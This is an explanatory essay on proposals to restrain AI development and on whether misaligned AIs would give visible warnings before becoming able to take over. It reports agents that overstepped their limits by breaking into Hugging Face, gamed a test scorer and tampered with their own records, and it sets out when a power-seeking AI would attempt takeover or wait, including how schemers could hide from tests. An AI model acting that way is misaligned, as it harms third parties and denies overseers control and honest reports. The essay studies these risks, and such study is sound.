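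In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay of March 2026, Carlsmith gives the basic argument. Making each generation of AI safe takes time, and if developers move on too soon, people may lose control for good. He thinks that anyone who accepts this but still rules out slowing down has no plan for the cases in which survival requires it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself.)

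Restraint can mean a halt, a limit on certain kinds of system, or a slower pace. Under a halt, nobody may train an AI stronger than the best existing one until the world agrees that it is safe to continue. Under a limit on kinds, developers could build a far better AI for designing drugs, but not one that pursues goals of its own in every field. Under a slower pace, they could build a stronger AI once they had good evidence that it would be safe, and would have to meet the same test for its successor. A halt prevents the first critical try for as long as it lasts. A slower pace may still lead to that try, but people would know more by then and could stop before reaching it.

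### A halt by treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers, includes a draft treaty for a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would check the other's compliance for itself.

The treaty would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither below 10²². Some companies have already trained models above the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

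To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the few companies that make them, and monitor their use, at first with inspectors on site. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they could pass 10²² in about a week, so enforcing the lower threshold would depend more on whistleblowers and other sources of information.

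The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The MIRI researchers dislike this but see no alternative, because better algorithms can make AI more capable without more chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and intelligence work. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project.

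The MIRI researchers admit that their plan would mean losing the benefits of stronger AI, giving up the American lead, and exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse their power to track chips and researchers. The MIRI researchers think the present course is worse in this respect, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also concede that the treaty leaves existing chips in place, so a country that broke it might build superintelligence before others could intervene. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might give other countries a decade or more of warning. The plan would also fail if somebody found a way to build superintelligence with little computation, and the researchers say the political will for it does not yet exist.

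### A limit on certain kinds of system

The MIRI treaty makes exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) bases its proposal on distinctions of this kind. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the advocacy organisation the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, was highly capable but could only play Go. An AI that answers questions on any subject but takes no action is general but not autonomous. Aguirre calls systems like these "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide almost everything people want from AI.

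Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind any AI's output at 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. The first cap was larger than any AI had needed when he wrote, and is a thousand times MIRI's upper limit. He relies on the caps to prevent superintelligence. Because they are too blunt to prevent a less powerful but still dangerous AI, he adds strict liability for systems that are capable, general and autonomous all at once. Their makers would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and executives could in some cases be personally liable. A company could avoid this by showing that its AI was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Regulators would later require licences, with the strictest demands on the most capable systems.

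The main difficulty is keeping AI tools from becoming the kind of AI that Aguirre wants to prohibit. He acknowledges that greatly improving an AI in one of the three respects tends to improve it in the others, and that a very capable general AI may be easy to make autonomous. A world full of such tools might therefore be only a small step from having the prohibited AIs. Carlsmith expects people to lose more of AI's benefits under this approach than Aguirre hopes. He also sees it as a transitional stage, because a permanent limit would need permanent enforcement.

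Aguirre doesn't think people could instead rely on a chain of AIs in which each aligns the next. He imagines a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. The company will look after the fern only as much as its leaders happen to care about ferns. Each AI might be able to shape its successor's motives, which no child in the story can do. But the story still illustrates how a chain could seem to work at every step and fail anyway.

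### What restraint could cost

Even a perfectly run pause delays whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 argument by Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people now alive. If superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, each year of delay means some of them die before they can benefit. The value of a pause therefore depends on how quickly it reduces the danger, and Bostrom concludes that a delay of more than a few years is rarely worthwhile.

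Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Suppose safe superintelligence would end both dangers. If another year's delay cut the risk from misaligned AI by three percentage points, it would improve humanity's chance of surviving and also benefit the average person now alive. If it cut the risk by half a point, it would still improve humanity's chance, but the average person now alive would do better without the delay. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily pass both tests. He uses the same reasoning to argue against waiting for something close to proof of safety, since by then another year might reduce the danger very little.

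He worries most about the concentration of power. A national regulator can approve an AI without owning one, as the American aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. Rival countries may have no neutral body to do this. An American company asking an international body to approve its next model might have to show its methods to Chinese examiners, who could pass them to a secret project at home. Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, putting all development into one project, or letting the strongest country enforce the rules on everyone else. But the leading country would be reluctant to share, and the other two options would give somebody enormous power.

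Restraint could also help authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones, and Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. A badly designed pause might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He still supports serious efforts at restraint, and thinks some will probably be necessary if alignment is hard. But he rejects the view that people should give up technical safety work to campaign for a ban.

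How long a pause must last depends on what it is for. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make humans more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, because the enhanced people would have to grow up and then do the research at human speed. He would rather have AIs do alignment research, which could take much less time. That kind of pause must leave fairly capable AIs running, so it also requires control. MIRI's researchers call reliance on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, which is one reason they prepare for a pause lasting decades.

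### Slowing down in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*; full text in Clark, *Import AI 467*). The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate, field-wide slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute had gone much further. Over 50,000 people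 signed its call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

Before the July statement appeared, OpenAI had paused some of its own work because its agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned run while it looked for more evidence of alignment, which is close to the slower pace Carlsmith recommends. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research,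 and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The largest run began on 28 August, according to its later statement *Path to Astra*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

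OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models that month, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October and had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

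The September pause lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after repairing weaknesses it had found in its defences. It announced this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. A leading company had therefore stopped valuable work twice within a few months, but it decided for itself when to resume, and neither pause limited its rivals.

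### Whether one company's pause is enough

A company with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. If it was going to be the first to build an AI with takeover ability, its pause may also delay the first critical try by up to six months. If it is level with its rivals, they may make that try just as soon even if it pauses. A company that drops out can still do safety research for everyone, but it cannot make the others use the results.

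The same limit applies to countries. In late 2025, *An International Agreement* estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but left everyone else free to continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing, whatever the others do. Carlsmith thinks the situation could be more like a stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag if they all cooperate, but each is better off chasing a hare if the others leave. In his example, a country expects a 10% chance of extinction if neither it nor its rival rushes to build superintelligence, 50% if it builds it first, and 60% if its rival does.

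To complete the example, suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, and a compromise between the two at 75. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 50 to the country and holding back only 20. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 50, but holding back is worth 67.5. Each side therefore wants to do what it expects the other to do, and a credible promise to slow down could change the outcome. But if the country thought a world led by its rival was as bad as extinction, and valued the compromise at 50, holding back would be worth only 45 even if the rival also held back. The country would then rush whatever its rival did. A government that did not believe in the danger might do the same.

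### Whether limits on compute would last

Algorithms improve, so developers need less computation each year to train an equally capable AI. *An International Agreement* puts the reduction at a factor of three a year. If that continued, an AI that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. The 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring could then train it in about nine days instead of two years.

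Carlsmith uses a similar estimate, that the computation needed halves every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could then match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could in about four and a half. The halving time is uncertain. If it were five months, the project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need less than a year and a half, and if it were 14 months, nearly four years.

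Progress would probably be slower during a real pause, because researchers need many chips for their experiments and fewer people would work on AI. But it could be faster if AIs did the research, and it could come in jumps. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments could lower the limits over time, but they might eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI's researchers consider wrong even if it is possible.

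This is why their treaty restricts research, which is the hardest part to verify. A data centre needs a lot of power and equipment, but a small team could work on algorithms almost anywhere. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after agreeing not to. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research frightening in itself. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for a few years, perhaps a fair bit longer, but doubts that it could do so for decades. The limits on compute therefore seem better suited to giving alignment researchers more time than to preventing superintelligence permanently.

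### Stopping early or late

If limits on AI development become less effective over time, starting them too soon could waste them. Pausing close to when AIs become able to take over would also give researchers more capable AIs to study and use for safety work. By then, clearer evidence of danger might also have persuaded more governments to act. Carlsmith expects political will to change a great deal as AI transforms more of people's lives.

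*An International Agreement* nevertheless argues for stopping early, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. If developers train one that can cause a catastrophe, governments must not only ban further training but also control every computer that could run it, which requires more intrusive monitoring. By then there would be more chips to find, and perhaps secret facilities. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent a great deal on an AI will be under pressure to use it, and that somebody may leak or steal it even if the company holds back.

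Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests another problem with waiting. Companies can easily promise to stop later while the danger seems distant, but they will find it harder to do so once stopping would help a close competitor. But concern among the companies' own employees and leaders grew considerably during 2026.

Governments could prepare now for a later halt, for example by tracking chips and agreeing on inspections. The July signatories wanted tools for slowing development, though they did not specify which. Preparation would make a late halt quicker and easier to verify. But someone would still have to decide to stop when the next model was expected to bring large profits and might well be safe. A government that waited for certainty could fail to act before AI was able to kill everyone.

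## Whether a misaligned AI would fail visibly before it could win

A government that waits for clearer evidence of danger is relying on misaligned AIs to reveal themselves while people can still respond. Barak expects that they will, through harms that start small and grow. His critics answer that an AI able to do moderate harm would also understand that causing such harm would get it shut down. They think it would behave well and wait, and might use the time to pass its goals on to later models.

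Each side could be right about some AIs. An AI that wants power has to choose whether to try to take it now or wait, and a short calculation shows what the choice depends on.

### When an AI would try

Suppose winning is worth *W* to the AI, being caught is worth *F*, and waiting is worth *C*. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Trying is better than waiting when this exceeds *C*, which means

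*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

Suppose an AI values winning at 100 and being caught at 0. If it values waiting at 20, it tries once its chance of success passes 20%. An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon might value waiting at only 5, and would try once its chance passed 5%. One that expects its successors to share its goals might value waiting at 60, because they could win later, and would hold back until its chance reached 60%.

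These values of waiting can come from the AI's estimate of how likely its goals are to survive. Suppose it thinks that in a few years an AI with its goals would have an 80% chance of winning. Waiting is then worth 5 if it sees a chance of about 6% that its goals will survive until then, 20 if it sees a 25% chance, and 60 if it sees a 75% chance. Early attempts are therefore more likely if developers often replace their models with ones that have different goals, and may be less likely if they train each model on the output of the last, since this could pass on its goals.

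People are also more likely to survive a takeover attempt and learn from it if the AI is impatient. An AI that tries when its chance of success is 5% fails 19 times out of 20, leaving people alive and forewarned, while one that waits until its chance is 60% fails only two times in five. Even fairly early attempts are a dangerous way to learn, since people would have only about a 51% chance of surviving three independent attempts that each had a 20% chance of success.

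Harsh consequences for a captured AI discourage attempts, but they also reduce the number of warnings. Suppose developers would respond to a failed attempt by retraining every model that shared the AI's goals, and the AI values this at −100. If waiting is still worth 20, the chance of success the AI needs before it would make an attempt rises from 20% to 60%. If being caught were instead worth 10, perhaps because developers had promised to preserve the AI, the chance it needs would fall to about 11%.

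The AI might also settle for less than the world, a possibility central to Barak's case. Suppose it values control of the world at 100, control of a company at 40, and waiting at 20. If it has a 10% chance of taking over the world and a 60% chance of taking over the company, an attempt on the world is worth 10 and an attempt on the company is worth 24. It would therefore go after the company, and people would probably find out. An AI that cared only about total control would wait.

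All this assumes that the AI's chance of success rises gradually. If one model has a 10% chance and the next has 70%, an AI with a threshold of 20% makes its first attempt when its chance is already 70%. One of Barak's critics expects the range of middling chances to be narrow, and thinks developers might skip that range by moving straight to a much stronger model.

So whether warnings come depends on how long an AI expects to last, whether it sees other AIs as allies, how much it fears being caught, and whether it would settle for a smaller gain. It also depends on how well the AI judges its own chances, because an overconfident one would try too early.

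### Making an AI try too early

A reader of Barak's essay gave an example in which developers cause such a misjudgement on purpose. An AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act when it believes the chance has reached 23%. If its estimate is accurate, it behaves well for 22 days and then makes an attempt with a 23% chance of success. If its developers can make it overestimate its chance by five points, it acts on day 18, when the true chance is 18%.

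The developers have brought the warning forward by five days and cut the risk by five points, but they have still run an 18% risk of losing everything. If they could mislead the AI by 15 points, it would act on day 8 at a risk of 8%. They would have to do this without knowing its threshold, or even whether it uses one, and an AI that suspected the trick could correct for it. If the developers contained the attempt, they would still have to make the next AI hold back at 23%, and the reader who proposed the example admitted to having no idea how.

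No developer could responsibly plan to learn this way, but the example shows why it helps if safeguards are stronger than an AI believes. Such safeguards lower the AI's real chance of success without making it more inclined to wait.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

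The direct harm was limited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or its customers' data.

OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, about a week after the attack had peaked. OpenAI took another day to connect the alarm to the break-in. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs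 and failed to act on them. *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace* quotes a TIME passage in which an employee said that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while".

OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't monitoring these tests that way. It has also clarified who must respond to an alarm and who can stop a run. For the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

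Other companies have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

Barak's argument requires somebody to recognise a visible failure and people outside the company to hear about it. The agents' behaviour was visible inside OpenAI for more than seven weeks before the company understood how serious it was. The public learned of it after the agents had attacked another firm, and might have heard much less if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems.

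### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Before these findings, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

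The formula helps to explain why they took such risks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An agent would fail such a task whether it gave up or cheated unsuccessfully. Waiting and being caught were therefore worth about the same, which puts the threshold close to zero, so even a small chance of success was worth taking. Agents that recruited others for risky experiments argued that the recruits had no score left to lose.

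The attack is good evidence that AIs with nothing to lose will fail visibly. It is weak evidence about an AI that hopes to take over the world later, because that AI would have a lot to lose and therefore a reason to wait.

Some of the agents' behaviour does bear on whether AIs would wait for one another. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and sought access that might help the group, while others risked failing so that the rest could learn something. An AI that gives up its own score for a peer might also give up its chance of power for a successor, and so have more reason to wait. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, considers this cooperation the most worrying part of the attack, and fears that AIs are better at coordinating than humans and much faster.

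But most of the activity came from copies of a single model, so we can learn little from it about how AIs of different origins would treat each other. The agents also got in one another's way, and a small minority called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Of the 533 agents active in the main phase of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

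The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions in about 7% of the cases examined, always on a small scale. The tampering was aimed at the automatic scorer, though it looks like scheming. In Greenblatt's summary of the findings, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

### Which prediction the attack supports

These events fit Barak's prediction well. The misbehaviour developed over months, people at the company saw some of it early, and it did real damage while AIs were still far from being able to kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the claim that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

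Some of Barak's critics had expected less warning than this. Kokotajlo told him in 2025 that he expected no incidents in which an AI schemed against its maker, took over the maker's data centre or won the trust of its leaders, and then did further mischief before anyone caught it. He said that if he did expect such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful. The July agents came close to his description, though they were scheming for a test score.

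The attack is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect weaker AIs to give some warnings. Suppose Barak's view implied a 90% chance of an incident like this by 2026, and a rival view, on which AIs give almost no warning, implied 30%. Someone who was undecided between the two should now favour Barak's by three to one. But if the rival view allowed for warnings from weak AIs and implied an 80% chance, their confidence in Barak's view should rise only from 50% to 53%. Any AIs that are waiting for a chance to win would also look the same as well-behaved ones, so no one can count them.

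Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, draws a darker conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had thought that a few agents might have broken out separately, and had assumed they wanted the answers. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack seemed to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, though she doesn't predict a takeover in that time. That operation could recruit later models and weaken the company's security until it controlled how the company built its AIs. By that point, governments and armies might depend on those AIs.

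Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression, and the rest of the way may be much harder. But her reasoning suggests when warnings could stop. An AI that its makers can replace next month has little to gain from waiting. Once it can survive in secret, it has much more reason to wait, so its threshold for acting rises just as it becomes harder to catch. Cotra notes that the July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were concentrating on the scorer. Later groups could hide better, and companies might cover up what they found, so she is not sure that people will get another warning as clear before it is too late.

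### Whether people would understand a warning

A year before the attack, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that "superintelligences don't give warning shots" in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. They think any useful warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people could then blame the incident on that weakness.

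They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. If the terrorist had needed to trick the AI into helping, the companies might still argue for going faster, on the grounds that a more intelligent AI would have seen through the trick.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the harm an AI does will grow in proportion to its ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. People may see a series of escape attempts, each slightly more competent than the last, and dismiss each one as nothing new. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Developers have since seen both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as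 a collective shrug.

Even an alarming failure helps only if people can find its cause. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable fault, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies merely retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

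After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further and looked back through its training records. It found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training had rewarded the cheating, but OpenAI says only that this may have contributed, which falls well short of identifying the cause. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their agreement with the company excluded its planned repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training caused such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would reliably address it. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

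Hugging Face used an openly available Chinese model to analyse the attack after the safeguards on closed models led them to refuse. *When guardrails go wrong* took this as a point in favour of open models, because closed ones had failed to help the defence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander objects that the open model defended nothing, since it only helped to analyse the records after the attackers had got what they wanted. He also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for being reassured that the harm was small, comparing him to a patient who learns that he has cancer and is relieved because the first symptom is only a mild cough.

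Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says its writer had thought extinction unlikely, partly because politicians and the public would crush the AI companies once the danger became real. The writer still believes this and thinks the attack could be the necessary jolt, but thinks society is mostly not waking up.

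But the 2026 attack drew more than a "collective shrug". Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training in response. Zvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and that one of them cited the attack as a reason. Alexander finds it odd that anyone who had read about AI risk was surprised, but he now thinks most people accept an obvious problem only once it happens. He thinks this habit still gives people "a few extra chances along the way", though he expects a real superintelligence to avoid giving suitable warnings.

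### Which warnings would lead to action

In 2026, some supporters of a halt to AI development tried to work out what kind of event would be enough to bring one about. It would have to be reasonably likely and come early enough for people to respond. It should be vivid, sudden and unexpected, because people get used to gradual change. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and somebody would need to have a suitable policy ready.

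If a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic, it would alarm people, but they might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models. People would also want AI to help develop treatments. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, yet countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares add that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though nobody had ruled out a laboratory leak.

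Military uses of AI could encourage governments to pursue more capable AI instead of warning them against it. A government that sees a rival's AI win battles will probably want a better one. Frightening steps can also pass without much notice if they come one at a time. In April 2026, Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, and robot assaults of this kind have mostly been reported as defence industry news.

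Attacks on essential services seem more promising as warnings. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, Americans queued for petrol and the White House got involved, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. More sophisticated attacks had cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine a few years earlier, but only for hours, and they made little impression outside the security profession. Disruption to daily life apparently matters more than technical skill. By this standard, the attack on Hugging Face was a poor warning for the general public. It was sudden and AI was plainly responsible, but it disrupted few people's lives. People could also easily conclude that the answer was better computer security.

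If a warning had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions for success, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. With five such warnings, also independent of each other, the chance that at least one would meet every condition is about 60%. But the conditions are not really independent, and repeated warnings can make people indifferent instead of alarmed. The supporters of a halt conclude that it is quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response. They leave open whether a series of smaller shocks and imperfect laws could produce one in time.

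People have the most control over whether a policy is ready. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor disaster caused by a weak AI could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments had already prepared one. MIRI's draft treaty is an example of such preparation, but a government that had drafted only a computer security law would probably pass that instead.

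## Whether lessons from weaker AIs hold for stronger ones

After a warning, a government might stop development altogether. If development continues, people rely on developers to correct what went wrong. Developers can test a correction only on the AIs they have, but it must keep working in later AIs, including any that could take over.

### How much the situation changes

In an online discussion that Barak joined about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one reader agreed that an AI whose mistakes people can survive is in a different situation from one whose mistakes kill them. But the reader said the two situations might be alike in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The reader thought Yudkowsky's argument was too abstract to show that moving to stronger AIs carries a high risk of failure.

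Another reader thought the difference was obvious, because an AI has much more incentive to turn against people once it could confidently take over, whereas a machine gains nothing by breaking down in Australia. But this reader had little to add to that argument and suspected that the two sides had different intuitions.

People who disagree about whether lessons from weaker AIs hold for stronger ones may be picturing different kinds of correction. Correction might change what an AI wants, or only what it expects to get away with. A cashier whose training made her honest will leave the till alone even when the security camera is off, but one who learned only that the camera works may start to steal. Similarly, gaining the ability to overpower humans matters much less if earlier corrections changed what the AI wants.

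Barak expects lessons to carry over if stronger AIs are scaled-up versions of present ones. In the book's scenario, an AI develops its own goals during a 16-hour run on 200,000 GPUs. Barak considers such a run a small addition to all the training before it, so he doesn't believe an alignment method could work before the run and fail completely after it. A critic replied that things often change with scale. For instance, a model trained lightly on an imperfect measure of good behaviour may look good, while one trained hard exploits the measure's flaws. Barak accepted that problems could get worse at scale, but thought people would see this happening.

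He also says that developers can often trace misbehaviour to its cause, such as rewarding a model for pleasing users or for passing programming tests. They would then know where to look if a stronger AI misbehaved for the same reason, but the cause could be different. Another critic thinks that when a present model schemes in an elaborate test, it is more or less acting out a story, whereas a much stronger AI might scheme because it had correctly worked out that taking over would serve its goals. Training a model not to act out such stories would not make that conclusion false.

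A correction could carry over perfectly to a stronger AI and still not be enough. Suppose training always leaves an AI giving slightly too much weight to output and slightly too little to safety. This error would cause a few avoidable injuries if the AI ran one workshop, but it could kill millions if the AI ran every factory in the world and nobody could overrule it. Participants in the discussion treated this as a separate problem from whether alignment methods transfer. Even if those methods keep working, people may need each generation to be better aligned than the last.

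### Testing up to level 5 and relying on level 8

Greenblatt, who also took part, thinks researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, including in AIs that scheme without being trained to. But he described a case in which this would be very hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that schemers above capability level 5 can reliably hide, and that AIs at level 8 could together take over. Researchers catch schemers at level 4, devise a correction and confirm that it works. Above level 5, their tests find no scheming whether or not the correction still works.

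If each generation is half a level more capable than the last, five generations lie between 5 and 8. All five would pass every test whether the correction had held or failed. If the correction has an independent 95% chance of surviving each of the six steps from 5 to 8, it has about a 74% chance of surviving them all. Engineers can usually tolerate a 5% failure rate at each step because they notice a failure and repair it before the next step, but they would not notice this one.

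The schemers that researchers catch are the easiest ones to catch. A schemer caught below level 5 might be unusually impatient, or bad at judging when someone is watching, and a correction aimed at those weaknesses might have little effect on a patient AI that can tell when someone is watching.

Greenblatt also mentions more ordinary obstacles. Capable AIs are expensive to make, so researchers may have only a few distinct ones to study. The researchers may also be in a great hurry if AI has begun to speed up its own development. Companies might react very badly to clear evidence of danger.

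Researchers could narrow the gap by creating schemers that don't share one another's goals, which would have less reason to wait and might accept a deal from their developers. If this let researchers catch schemers up to level 7, the corrections they develop would have to hold over one untested level instead of three. Greenblatt's *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers* (2025) proposes repeating this kind of work as a strategy for handling scheming.

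Greenblatt has also asked whether researchers can study scheming by training AIs to act like schemers. They would then know what each model was hiding and could check whether their methods found it. But a schemer trained on purpose might hide differently from one that arose by itself. *AuditBench* (2026) used this approach with less dangerous traits. It trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model (parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size) to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to admit to it. The models admitted to their behaviours less often afterwards, so a developer who judged them by their admissions would have thought they had improved.

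Barak still expects useful insights from current and upcoming models, though one of those insights may be that the problem is growing and nobody has a good solution yet.

### When misbehaviour disappears

Developers can penalise only the misbehaviour they notice. An AI that never cheats avoids the penalty, but so does one that cheats only when nobody will find out. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that developers cannot tell these two apart using any data from training. To do so, they would have to score behaviour that nobody observes, which is impossible by definition.

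Suppose training could produce any of 100 versions of a model. Ten never cheat, ten cheat only in secret, and 80 cheat openly. Penalties eliminate the 80 that cheat openly. The observed share of cheats falls from 80% to zero, yet half the remaining versions cheat in secret. The observed share would have fallen by the same amount if 19 of the remaining 20 were honest and only one cheated in secret.

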